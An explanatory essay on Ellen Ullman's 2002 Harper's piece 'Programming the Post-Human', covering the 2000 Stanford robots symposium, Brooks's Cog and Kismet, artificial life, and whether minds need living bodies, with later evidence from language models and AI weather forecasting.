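# Ellen Ullman's "Programming the Post-Human" (Harper's, 2002)

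## The essay, its author and the MIT robots

"Programming the Post-Human" is an essay by the American software engineer and writer Ellen Ullman. Harper's Magazine published it in October 2002, and Ullman reprinted it, with changes, in her book *Life in Code* (2017). It is about attempts, then under way in several laboratories, to build humanlike robots and to write software with properties of living things, such as reproduction and adaptation (a field called artificial life, or ALife). By "post-human" Ullman means a nonbiological, sentient being whose abilities exceed those of humans. Strictly, "sentient" means able to feel and to have experiences. Ullman sometimes uses the word that way, but she often uses it to include intelligence and selfhood as well.

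Ullman had worked as a programmer since 1978. Her memoir *Close to the Machine* came out in 1997. Salon's *Elegance and Entropy* (1997) reported that she was still writing code then and differed from her colleagues mainly in writing about the experience. It summarized her picture of the job as a conflict between the exactness computers require and the disorder of life. The artificial intelligence of the late 1970s and early 1980s had attracted her because it seemed to let a programmer ask what a human being is, a question she had associated with the humanities, but she was already disappointed in the field when she came to the robots.

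Ullman explained her motive in an interview she gave while still drafting the essay, excerpted online as *Newish interview with Ellen Ullman*. She said that engineers were claiming to be on the verge of creating life and, left to themselves, would build whatever they could. She thought the definition of "alive and sentient" was "much too important to leave to engineers" and that a much wider part of society had to join the discussion. Her worry had some basis, since Rodney Brooks, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, had told her that one could think about the definition of life for five hundred years or spend a few years making some.

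### The Stanford panel

The essay opens at a public symposium held at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, titled "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, convened it. The announcement, forwarded to a mailing list in Engelbart's (2000) *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, lists four main speakers: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, and John Holland, a pioneer of artificial life. Kurzweil and Moravec had each published a book in 1999 predicting that machines would overtake people within the century. Although the symposium fell on April Fools' Day, Kevin Kelly, one of the panelists, wrote in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* that the question was serious.

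In a talk transcribed under the title *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, the speaker, evidently Moravec, estimated that a computer running a billion instructions per second matched the brain of a guppy. He forecast four generations of household robot. The first, at the level of a lizard, would only run its programs, and the second, at the level of a mouse, would learn from reward and punishment. The third would rehearse its actions in an internal simulation of the world, including people's feelings, and the fourth would reason abstractly. He expected this progression to take thirty or forty years.

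Ullman watched from the balcony of a hall so full that people sat on the steps. Hofstadter began by announcing that he had decided to "eliminate naysayers" from the panel. An eyewitness report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, confirms both points, putting the overflow crowd at 700 to 800 and describing Hofstadter's admission that he had stacked the deck. The panel was less uniform than Ullman's account suggests. Joy warned the audience about self-reproducing machines running out of control, and Kurzweil mocked him for it; Ullman's reprinted text leaves Joy out. But Joy objected that such machines would be dangerous, and nobody on the panel was there to argue that a mind might need a living brain. Ullman's essay tries to supply that argument.

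Hofstadter illustrated his own view with a cartoon of a fish that finds the idea of life on dry land ridiculous, while a frog croaks out of frame. He said it was more amazing that life had come from inert matter than that it should change its substrate, the material that carries it, from carbon to something like silicon. This assumes what philosophers call functionalism, the view that a mind is defined by what its parts do, so other materials could carry one too. He then said, "without nostalgia or regret" in Ullman's words, that he really wondered whether there would be human beings.

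Her phrase may well be a fair description of Hofstadter's manner that afternoon. His own recollections suggest why he was calm. In *Doug Hofstadter*, he told the podcast host Kim that he had long expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, and so had not worried. But he had been brooding on the matter for some time before Stanford. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that in about 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether our machine successors would count as "us" in the way our great-great-grandchildren will. A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093.

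Ullman's phrase should not stand as a summary of Hofstadter, because he expressed a great deal of regret later. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes him saying in a 2008 interview that a world with AI "would be too alien for me". He was much more upset by the arrival of capable language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He told Kim that their arrival was like a tidal wave, that it left him depressed, and that humanity seemed about to be eclipsed. He told Horgan that he was "very frightened" and wondered whether the title should now say 2033.

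Hofstadter has wavered on whether such systems have minds. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, he put machine consciousness at least decades away. With Kim he went much further, granting that if what ChatGPT produces has meaning, then there are also ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness. Yet in a letter that Marcus reprinted in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he dismisses chatbots' passages about their own awareness as glib. He writes that being an "I" is about experience in the physical world, about suffering and joy and the fear of death, which is close to Ullman's view.

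### Brooks: from insects to a humanoid

Ullman's other main encounter took place at MIT in early March 2001. Photographs of insectlike robots hung on the walls of Brooks's office, and a robotic doll he had made for the toy company Hasbro lay in a corner. His work up to then had run from the insectlike robots to the doll.

Brooks had made his name by attacking the usual way of controlling a robot. A conventional machine of the 1970s took in a scene, built an internal map of it, planned a route, and only then moved. This worked badly. In 1979 the Stanford cart took about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room, as the speaker in *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100* recalled. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986) Brooks proposed doing without the central map, since the robot could always look at the room itself. He stacked simple layers of control,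 each linking sensors to motors by itself. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward places it could see in the distance. A higher layer could override a lower one, and if the higher layer failed, the lower one carried on.

Genghis, a six-legged walking robot that Brooks described in 1989, shows how much this could achieve. Its controller consisted of 57 small state machines. One set lifted the legs in sequence. Another detected a lifted leg and swung it forward. A separate machine added up the positions of all six legs and, whenever one had moved forward, pushed the others back a little. Because those feet were on the ground, the body moved forward. None of these machines contained a model of the terrain or of a walking body, but the robot could walk on rough ground. Researchers call this emergence, meaning complex behaviour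 that arises from many simple interactions and that no part plans.

In 1993 Brooks turned to building Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms but no legs. His group argued that human intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world and on interacting with other people, so a machine meant to acquire anything like it should have a roughly human form. Cog learned to reach toward what its cameras fixed on, and could turn a crank or play with a Slinky by letting the mechanics of its arms settle into the object's rhythm.

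Brooks's insect-based methods did not extend to social life, and he told Ullman that his group was "trying to introduce a theory of mind", the ability to understand that others have beliefs, wants and feelings different from one's own. Ullman says he looked like a man stepping off a brink. The work was more modest than the phrase suggests. In his 2001 doctoral thesis, Brian Scassellati used psychologists' accounts of how this ability develops in children to build its earliest stages on Cog: finding faces and eyes, telling things that move by themselves from things that have been pushed, and following the direction of a person's head to the object in front of it. Nothing in Cog represented what another person believed. Ullman's reprinted essay refers only to Brooks's "new robot", but she almost certainly meant Cog.

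### How Kismet worked

Kismet, the robot Ullman describes at greatest length, was a head without a body. Cynthia Breazeal built it in the late 1990s as Brooks's doctoral student and gave it large blue eyes, movable brows and lips, and ears that Ullman compares to a rabbit's. Breazeal described the design in several papers, most fully in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (2003).

Cameras in and between the robot's eyes picked out motion, bright colours, skin tones and faces. An attention system weighted these signals, added them together and turned the eyes toward the strongest combined signal. The visitor wore a microphone, and the software measured the pitch and loudness of the voice but ignored the words.

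Kismet had three underlying "drives", called social, stimulation and fatigue. Each was a number that drifted over time, and the right kind of event moved it back toward a middle range. People satisfied the social drive, and toys satisfied the stimulation drive. Too little contact pushed a drive out of range in one direction, and too much, such as a face very close to the cameras, pushed it out in the other. The fatigue drive built up while the robot was running, until Kismet closed its eyes and "slept", which reset all three drives.

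The robot's emotional state was a point in a space with three dimensions: arousal, valence (how good or bad the situation was for the robot) and stance (how far to approach or withdraw). Events and drives were each tagged with values on these dimensions. A scolding voice lowered valence, while a looming object raised arousal and turned stance toward withdrawal. The tagged signals fed into a set of competing processes that Breazeal named after emotions, including joy, fear, disgust and sorrow. The most strongly activated process set the facial expression, which the software blended from a few basic expressions according to the current point in the space. It also favoured a type of behaviour. Fear went with escape, disgust with turning away, and interest with orienting toward whatever caused it.

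When a visitor leaves the room, Kismet's social drive begins to drift, and the behaviour system switches to looking for people. It raises the weight on skin tones in the attention system, so that a passing face now draws the robot's attention more strongly than a bright toy. If someone comes back and sits at a comfortable distance, the drive returns to its middle range, valence rises, and the ears and brows go up. If the visitor then leans in and waves both hands, the drive overshoots, fear prevails over the other states, and the head pulls back until the person gives it room. If nobody comes for a long time, sorrow is activated, and the ears droop and the face falls. Breazeal designed this display to make a bystander come over and restore the drive. Ullman has this last case in mind when she writes that Kismet would "suffer" without attention. Her quotation marks are fair, since she disputes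 whether such states deserve to be called emotions. She is less exact in saying that the robot was designed to learn from people as a child would. Learning was the long-term aim, but Breazeal and her colleagues had built in by hand nearly everything Kismet did in these exchanges.

Kismet's displays did affect people. In one experiment, Breazeal and Lijin Aryananda asked five women, speaking English, French, German, Russian or Indonesian, to praise, scold and soothe Kismet and to get its attention, and to signal when they felt they had got the message across. The women judged this from the robot's face and posture, mostly without difficulty. After scolding it successfully, several turned to the experimenter in distress and said they felt terrible or guilty. The sample was very small, and one of the women already worked with the robot, but the reaction was strong, and the women knew they were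 talking to a machine.

A larger study had a similar outcome. In 2001 the sociologist Sherry Turkle, with Breazeal, Scassellati and a fourth colleague, introduced sixty children to Kismet and Cog, as they reported in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog* (2006). When a robot failed to respond, children tended to explain the fault as they would a playmate's mood, deciding that the robot was sleepy or unwell or did not like them. Scassellati showed some of the children the computers that ran Cog and let them control it, but this did little to change how they treated it. The study is evidence of what children attribute to a robot, but it could not show whether they were right.

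Work on Cog stopped in the early 2000s, and Breazeal moved on from Kismet to other social robots at the MIT Media Lab. Cog and Kismet both went to the MIT Museum.

### Two versions of the text

The version of the essay in *Life in Code* differs slightly from the one in Harper's, which Talbott (2002), editor of the technology newsletter NetFuture, quoted at length a month after it appeared. In the passage on individuality, the Harper's version reads: "It's not just a trick: there really is someone different in there." The book drops this sentence but keeps the one before it, which describes uniqueness as part of the mammalian strategy for living. The cut weakens the argument, because the missing sentence is Ullman's most direct answer to Brooks, who had told her that people are "a bunch of tricks". Without it, the passage establishes that individuals differ from one another, but readers must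 infer that there is someone inside.

The book also improves a phrase that Talbott had criticised. In 2002 Ullman wrote of "Evolution, that sloppy programmer", and he objected that she had adopted the computer metaphor she was attacking. In the book, evolution is "dismissed as a sloppy programmer", which returns the phrase to Kurzweil, its source in the essay. She may have made the change independently of his criticism.

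In both versions Ullman argues that computer science mistook its own tools, first the computer and later the swarm of small interacting programs, for a picture of the human being. She says that sentience grows out of a living body that needs food and can die, and that nobody can transfer it from that body to another substrate. She traces the origin of consciousness to the way social animals recognise one another as individuals. Brooks conceded to her that none of his robots could do this.

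## Computers, ants and accidents as models of a human being

Ullman begins her case against the roboticists with a history. She writes that in fifty years computer scientists have given three answers to the question "What are humans?", first that we are computers, then ants, then accidents. She traces both the computer and the ant to *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Much of her argument therefore depends on whether she reads Simon fairly.

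### Simon's computer and Simon's ant

Simon described an artifact as a meeting point between its inner workings and the surroundings it has to function in. He added that this view "applies equally well to many things that are not man-made", including everything that evolution has adapted to its circumstances. One of his examples was the white fur of Arctic animals, which a biologist can explain from the snow without knowing how hair gets its colour. Ullman takes the remark to mean that human beings have become "hollow artifacts" and that Simon has redefined life itself as artificial. The passage does not support this reading, because Simon argues that one method of explanation works for both clocks and bears, while still distinguishing artifacts from things that are "not man-made".

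Ullman has better evidence elsewhere in the book. Simon calls the computer "a member of an important family of artifacts called symbol systems" and names the human mind and brain as another member. Read literally, that makes the mind an artifact. The wording is probably just loose, but it rests on the view Ullman objects to, that minds and computers both work by manipulating symbols and that a psychologist can learn about one by studying the other.

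Ullman also complains that Simon never questioned the "if" in his phrase "if computers are organized somewhat in the image of man". This is unfair, because Simon and his colleague Allen Newell did test it, though only for puzzle-solving. The chapter that opens with the ant goes on to describe experiments on people, including adults who reasoned aloud while working out which digits the letters in a sum stood for. Simon and Newell compared transcripts of this kind of reasoning, step by step, with the running of a program written to solve the same puzzles. Simon said that he was setting the "whole person" aside to study the thinking one.

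Ullman accuses Kurzweil of the same circular reasoning, that because the mind is like a computer, we can learn about the mind by studying the computer. Kurzweil had less evidence to offer. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) relied largely on one software model of more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. The model could pick out a single speaker against background noise. Kurzweil expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

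Simon describes a single ant crossing a beach. Its path looks intricate, but the ant is simple, and the intricacy comes from the pebbles and ridges it steers around. Simon proposed to explore the same hypothesis with "human being" in place of "ant", and he counted much of what a person remembers as part of the environment, like the beach. Later researchers looked instead at the ant colony, a case of emergence in which many simple insects exchange chemical signals. Ullman notices this change and is right that it loses Simon's main point, the creature's interaction with its surroundings. It is odd, then, that she makes Simon the source of the colony idea. The best-known version of that idea was already in Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where an anteater talks with a colony whose individual ants understand nothing.

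### Artificial life and the accident of being human

The word "accident" comes from Christopher Langton, who organised the first workshop on artificial life in 1987. He wrote that the living things available for study are "dominated by accident and historical contingency". Ullman takes this to mean that humans are almost irrelevant to the definition of life. But Langton's point was about sampling, and it does not demean humans. All known organisms belong to one family tree, so a biologist cannot easily tell which of their features all life must have and which they merely inherited.

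Ullman's objection to the method is stronger. Researchers in the field usually isolated one property of life, such as reproduction, and studied it in software. She quotes Bruce Blumberg, an MIT researcher who animated virtual dogs, as saying of the field that "people aren't looking at life".

Thomas Ray's program Tierra is the best case to judge this by. The literary scholar Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, explains how it worked. Ray began with one self-copying program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. One part measured the program's length, another reserved that much memory, and a third did the copying. To get from one part to the next, the program read a short marker and searched nearby memory for its opposite, with 0s and 1s swapped, so that 1100 led it to 0011. Ray made bits flip at random and let copying sometimes go wrong. If a flip turned 1100 into 1110,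 the program looked for 0001 instead and could end up in a neighbouring program's code. Its line usually died out, but occasionally the neighbour's code copied it, producing a new type.

Ray left Tierra running overnight, hoping for a variation of an instruction or two, and found an ecology in the morning. It included parasites 45 instructions long that had lost their own copying code and used their hosts' code instead. In later runs, some hosts evolved to use a parasite's share of processor time to copy themselves.

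Ullman argues that Darwinian selection cannot produce life in a computer because code left to run by itself ends up "running amok" until a programmer steps in. Tierra is evidence against this, since Ray had built a simulated computer that could absorb mutations without crashing, and selection continued without anyone repairing the code. Her other reason is that evolution depends on creatures who feel the need to survive and know that they will die. This is a mistake, since bacteria evolve without knowing anything.

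Hayles has a better objection, which is that Tierra's output was just a bar chart of how many programs of each length existed at each moment. The chart became a story about creatures largely because of names like "mother cell" and "parasite", and a promotional video that gave the programs bodies like stylised ants.

### The tool and its builder

Ullman's main charge is that researchers keep "mistaking the tool for its builder". In the 1970s a program was one central set of instructions operating on a body of data, and researchers described the mind as a central, logical processor. By the 1990s programmers were assembling software from many small objects that sent each other messages, and researchers described the mind as something that emerges from many small interacting parts. On her account, researchers changed their theory of the mind because programming had changed, without anyone having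 discovered anything new about people, so their models reflect the habits of programmers.

Ullman asks whether cognitive science drives computing or the other way around, but influence has run in both directions. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of the brain as a network of simple switching cells in 1943, decades before object-oriented programming. John von Neumann borrowed their notation in 1945 to describe the design that most computers still follow. Alan Kay, who did much to invent object-oriented programming, has said that he pictured the objects as biological cells. The idea of organisms as mechanisms also predates programming, though Ullman suggests that biology got it from programmers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces attempts to explain living things by chemical matter and mechanisms to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

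Even if Ullman were right about where the models came from, they could still be true. The heart is a pump, and it would be one even if nobody could have thought so before seeing a pump. A suspicious origin only removes one reason for belief. If researchers would have likened the mind to the latest software whatever minds were like, their agreement is not evidence, and the model has to be judged by how well it predicts what people do. Simon attempted to test his model this way with his puzzle transcripts. The "ant colony in the mind" had much less evidence behind it, so her criticism weakens it most.

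Brooks (2002) had described the same pattern in *Beyond Computation*, published four months before Ullman's essay. He recalled a childhood book that compared the brain to a telephone exchange. Earlier books had compared it to a steam engine, and later ones to a digital computer and then a massively parallel one. He guessed that some children's book was already comparing it to the World Wide Web. He concluded that computation might be an inadequate tool for describing living things and that somebody should look for a better one. Ullman's conclusion that the whole enterprise was mistaken needs a further argument.

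The computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier had taken up a similar quarrel two years earlier in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), where he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs that included the view that people are nothing more than patterns of information. He thought that people who believed in intelligent machines were too forgiving of bad software and made themselves stupid to make it seem smart. For instance, they borrowed money they did not need so that crude programs would give them better credit ratings.

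Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers Lanier had named, told him to "Grow up and do some real criticism". Du Pasquier (2002) passed the line on to a mailing list in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, gives a longer and more useful extract, in which Dennett asks whether the totalists' dream is impossible, or possible but something we ought not to follow. He thought the best reading of Lanier combined the two, so that the dream is mistaken but people who take it seriously may build something else that is evil. The question also applies to Ullman. At Stanford she worried about beings who might surpass and perhaps control us, but nearly all her arguments are for impossibility, and the harm she describes is to our idea of ourselves.

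Brooks replied, in a remark Kurzweil quotes, that Lanier was "a closet Searlean", meaning a follower of the philosopher John Searle, who held that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. Kurzweil objected that Lanier, like Searle, assumed his conclusion. The objection has some force, since Lanier admitted that his refusal to count computers among the things deserving empathy rested ultimately on faith. Ullman wanted a better basis than faith, and whether she found one depends on her arguments about bodies and recognition rather than on the argument from programming styles.

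### What Brooks wrote in *Nature*

Ullman quotes Brooks in the journal *Nature* to show that the computer picture had spread to the natural sciences. She has him writing that the current scientific view takes living things to be machines made of "biochemicals", but the printed word is "biomolecules". More seriously, she leaves out that Brooks goes on to suggest this view may be missing something (*The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks 2001).

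Brooks's article is largely an admission of failure. He wrote that neither AI nor artificial life had produced anything a person could confuse with a living organism for more than an instant. AI systems did not seem as present or aware as even a simple animal, and artificial life fell far short of the complexity of the simplest cell. Engineers could model fluids, planets and nuclear explosions accurately, but their models of living systems never worked as well as the originals. Brooks suggested that the models might have a few wrong settings or be too simple, that the computers might be too slow, or that everyone might be missing something fundamental.

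Brooks gave most of his space to the last possibility. He compared it to simulating falling objects without knowing about mass. The fall looks right, and the error shows only when objects collide. The missing piece could be new physics, but he seemed more drawn to undiscovered mathematics, no stranger than computation had been in the 1930s. He suggested that some abilities might have to wait for it, such as telling objects from their background, reading facial expressions and recognising objects in general.

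He turned out to be wrong about those abilities. As an example of a wrong setting, he had suggested that neural networks might work much better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the usual three, but he thought this unlikely because somebody would already have stumbled on it. In 2012 a network with eight layers, trained on fast graphics chips and a very large set of labelled photographs, beat every rival at recognising objects by a wide margin. More layers, data and computing power achieved most of what he had expected to require a new principle. But that success was in perception. Nobody has built a living cell out of software, so his question about living things remains open.

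Ullman was right about Brooks's general outlook. *Flesh and Machines* (Talbott, 2003), a review named after Brooks's 2002 book, collects many passages in which Brooks calls himself, his children and everybody else machines. Brooks continued to believe that people are machines and to doubt that anyone yet knew what kind. In *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, Brooks (2019) calls himself a "materialist reductionist" and describes flatworms with about 2,000 neurons. If a surgeon puts a worm's brain in backwards, the animal walks backwards for a while and then adapts. He thinks growth and local adjustment explain this better than information processing does. He adds that he made the same point in *Nature* in 2001 and that it "didn't make a ripple".

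### "No Moore's Law for software"

The roboticists' optimism rested on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price. Ullman, speaking as a programmer, answered that chips need instructions and that "there is no Moore's Law for software". The larger a system grows, the harder it is to write reliable code for it. Lanier had gone further and proposed a reverse Moore's Law, in which software grows until it uses up the gains in hardware. He gave the example of indexing the files on his laptop, which had taken an hour ten years earlier and now took all night on a far faster machine.

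Kurzweil conceded part of this. In *Top KurzweilAI.net News of 2002*, Kurzweil and Angelica (2003) estimated that software productivity doubled around every five years, against every year for hardware. That is growth of roughly 15 percent a year, which is real but not explosive. Their best example was chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. In 2002 Deep Fritz examined only about three million a second but drew a match with the new champion, Vladimir Kramnik, because it was better at discarding weak lines of play.

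Neither side gave enough weight to a change in how people make software. Ullman imagined that an intelligent machine would need an enormous quantity of code, all written and repaired by hand. Engineers now write a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until a language model predicts its data well, rather than coding the model's abilities line by line. Kurzweil had suggested something similar in 2001, when he said that self-organising methods such as neural networks could grow more complex without becoming brittle. He also called the human brain a critical source of knowledge for the project, though not the only route, and engineers developed language models without copying the brain region by region.

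Ullman's real subject was reliability, which Lanier and Kurzweil had already argued about. Lanier called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends", and added that programs usually need much more than twice as long to solve a problem twice as large. Kurzweil answered that complex programs already landed aircraft and monitored patients in critical care with very few breakdowns, and that he knew of no crash caused by landing software. Both of his examples are programs with one narrow job, whereas Ullman had in mind a system of millions of interacting objects.

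Ullman's real subject was reliability, and cheap answers do not guarantee reliable code. There has also been progress on reliability, of a kind she did not foresee. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken twenty person-years. Each proof covers particular properties under stated limits, so a library with a proof can still misbehave in other ways.

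Ullman's slogan is roughly right for code that people write and repair by hand, where even Kurzweil claimed only a slow doubling, but it fails for trained networks. The network that won an object-recognition contest in 2012 owed much of its lead to more data and faster chips, so in that case better hardware did lead to better software.

### The hurricane

Ullman ends the essay by comparing sentience to a hurricane. Weather simulations work well for a few days, become "chancy" at three and fail at ten, and they predict fiercer storms less well. She writes, "Hurricanes are not something you predict; they're something you watch." She thinks a mind is likewise too complex to understand fully by rational means.

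As meteorology, this is out of date. The average error in the US National Hurricane Center's official three-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position has fallen from roughly 200 nautical miles in the early 2000s to under 100 in recent seasons. The three-day error in wind speed, which hardly changed for years, has fallen from nearly 20 knots to about 13.

AI models have since improved forecasts further. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in *Science* in 2023, makes a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90 percent of the measures its developers tested. In a preliminary comparison for the 2025 Atlantic season by Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, a newer DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of storm positions were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American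 physics-based model. That October, forecasters who had the DeepMind model among their guides predicted that Melissa, then a tropical storm, would quickly become a category 4 hurricane. It reached category 5 before striking Jamaica.

Ullman was right that weather forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow until, after about two weeks, the detail is lost. But this only limits the prediction of particular storms. A climate model run for simulated decades still produces hurricanes with eyes and spiral bands, although none of them matches a storm that ever happened. Similarly, someone who wanted to build a mind would have to make something that works as minds do, but would not have to predict what a particular person, such as Ullman, will say on a given day.

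The newer weather models weaken the comparison in another way. GraphCast learned from about four decades of reconstructed past weather, much as a language model learns from text, instead of calculating the physics of air and water. Ullman assumed people would have to understand a thing before they could reproduce what it does, but in both fields engineers got the results first and are still working out how the networks produce them.

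Her stronger point comes earlier in the essay, when she says of a robot's sentience that "it remains a simulation". This point doesn't depend on complexity, and Searle had already argued it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He wrote that a simulated fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm leaves everyone dry, so there is no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything. A more accurate simulation would not answer him, since even a perfect simulation of a hurricane would leave the computer room dry.

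Hofstadter had already taken up the hurricane in a 1981 dialogue for *Scientific American*. One character insists that a simulated hurricane is no hurricane, and another replies that "hurricane" may be the name of a pattern, which an observer could recognise in quite different materials. The reply is hard to accept for storms, since people mind the wind and the water, but it is plainly right for other things. A simulated calculator really adds, and Deep Blue's moves beat Kasparov. Searle's rainstorm is therefore the wrong comparison if "sentience" means intelligence, as it often does in Ullman's essay, but it may still be apt if the word means feeling, because pain could be more like wetness than like addition.

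## Whether a mind needs a living body

Ullman argues from evolution that a robot's sentience would only ever be a simulation. Intelligence, she writes, is one of the strategies that evolved to serve "the creatural striving for life". On this view, animals became clever because clever ones were better at finding food, escaping danger and raising young. Ullman therefore traces sentience to the body's desire to live, and asks where else it could come from. She concludes that machines and software cannot be sentient because they have no fear of death.

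When Ullman kept pressing Breazeal, Kismet's designer, to define "alive", Breazeal lost patience and asked, "Do you have to go to the bathroom and eat to be alive?" Ullman thought about this for some time and decided, "Maybe yes." She draws her evidence mostly from language, where "hunger" can mean any strong desire and "satisfied" can describe a stomach, a lover or a mind. She thought that a creature that neither ate nor excreted would be unable to understand huge parts of human life.

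Ullman's argument treats two claims as one. The first is that nothing without a living body could reach human intelligence or understand human life. The second is that nothing without such a body could feel. Her essay uses "sentience" for both, so support for either claim looks like support for both. The evolutionary premise does not establish the claim about intelligence. Eyes evolved because they helped animals eat and avoid being eaten, but a camera forms an image without any desire to eat.

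### Metaphors and chairs

Ullman's claim about intelligence relies on the work of the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who wrote *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). They hold that people reason mostly by unconscious metaphor and take most of their metaphors from the body. A child who watches a glass fill sees the level go up whenever there is more water, and later easily understands that prices go up. People also treat categories as containers. If robins are "in" the class of birds and birds are "in" the class of animals, then robins are animals, just as a coin in a purse in a bag is in the bag. Lakoff and Rafael Núñez extended the idea to mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). Ullman infers that something made of circuits might have its own logic, but that we might not recognise it as intelligence.

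Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, had similarly argued that sitting in chairs depends on people getting tired and on how their bodies bend. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs would be useless to us. A programmer trying to define "chair" would have to include all this, along with how people sit at an interview or in a deck chair, and would never finish. Ullman adds the feelings that go with chairs, such as relief after standing, boredom after sitting too long, and a person's feelings about their mother's ugly armchair.

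Dreyfus's objection was a good one against the AI of his time, when programmers wrote the facts in by hand. It has much less force against language models, which can explain why a flamingo would have trouble with a chair even though nobody has listed the uses of chairs for them. Lakoff and Johnson may be right about where human reasoning came from, but people have put the results into words, and a model that learns from those words picks up the metaphors of rising prices and nested categories without ever having filled a glass. At a meeting Ullman attended, Lakoff asked what the logic of a bat would be. A language model is a poor comparison with a bat, because it has learned mostly from human writing.

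Mathematics is the hardest case for Ullman's argument. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, so an embodied mind was involved, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A system without a body can now extend mathematics, even if mathematicians may have needed bodily metaphors to invent it.

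### How much of the body gets into words

Understanding human life is different from proving theorems, and researchers have collected data on it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words that several thousand people had rated under the same instructions. Seven of the scales measured qualities not directly about the body, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, including taste and sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular body part, such as a hand or the torso.

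People rate such things differently, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's were. In 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that were not about the body, they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

The models differed greatly, so these totals are weaker evidence for Ullman than they seem. All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of the human standard by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by 0.05, although neither can taste anything. Xu and colleagues link GPT-4's improvement to its training on images as well as text, since the scales most related to vision tended to improve most. This hardly explains the gain on taste, which was almost unrelated to vision in the human ratings.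 Movement remained a weakness. When the researchers compared which words came out as similar to each other, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-bodily scales, but much worse on movement.

More recent models rate words much as people do, but do badly when asked to list what they associate with them. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.89 set by disagreement among people. In another, the models listed what they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns, and the researchers sorted the answers into types, such as bodily experience, emotion and verbal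 association. The best correlation was 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people do, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

This is the best evidence I would expect a defender of Ullman to cite, and it supports a weaker claim than hers.

When asked, a model can report how much feeling people attach to a word, but unlike people, it does not bring up the feeling unprompted. Part of the difference may arise because companies train chatbots to give tidy, informative answers. Either way, the models organise concepts somewhat differently from people, and this has not kept them from human-level work.

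### Hands

Brooks built Cog on the theory that humanlike intelligence depends on having a body. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he accepts that language models succeeded with "none of the long expected grounding in experience", but he thinks handling objects is different.

Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores. Brooks objects that video leaves out touch. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed and she takes about four times as long, although she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch. Engineers spent more than a century learning to record sound and pictures,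 and those recordings gave learning systems data to train on, but nobody has a comparable way to record touch. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years.

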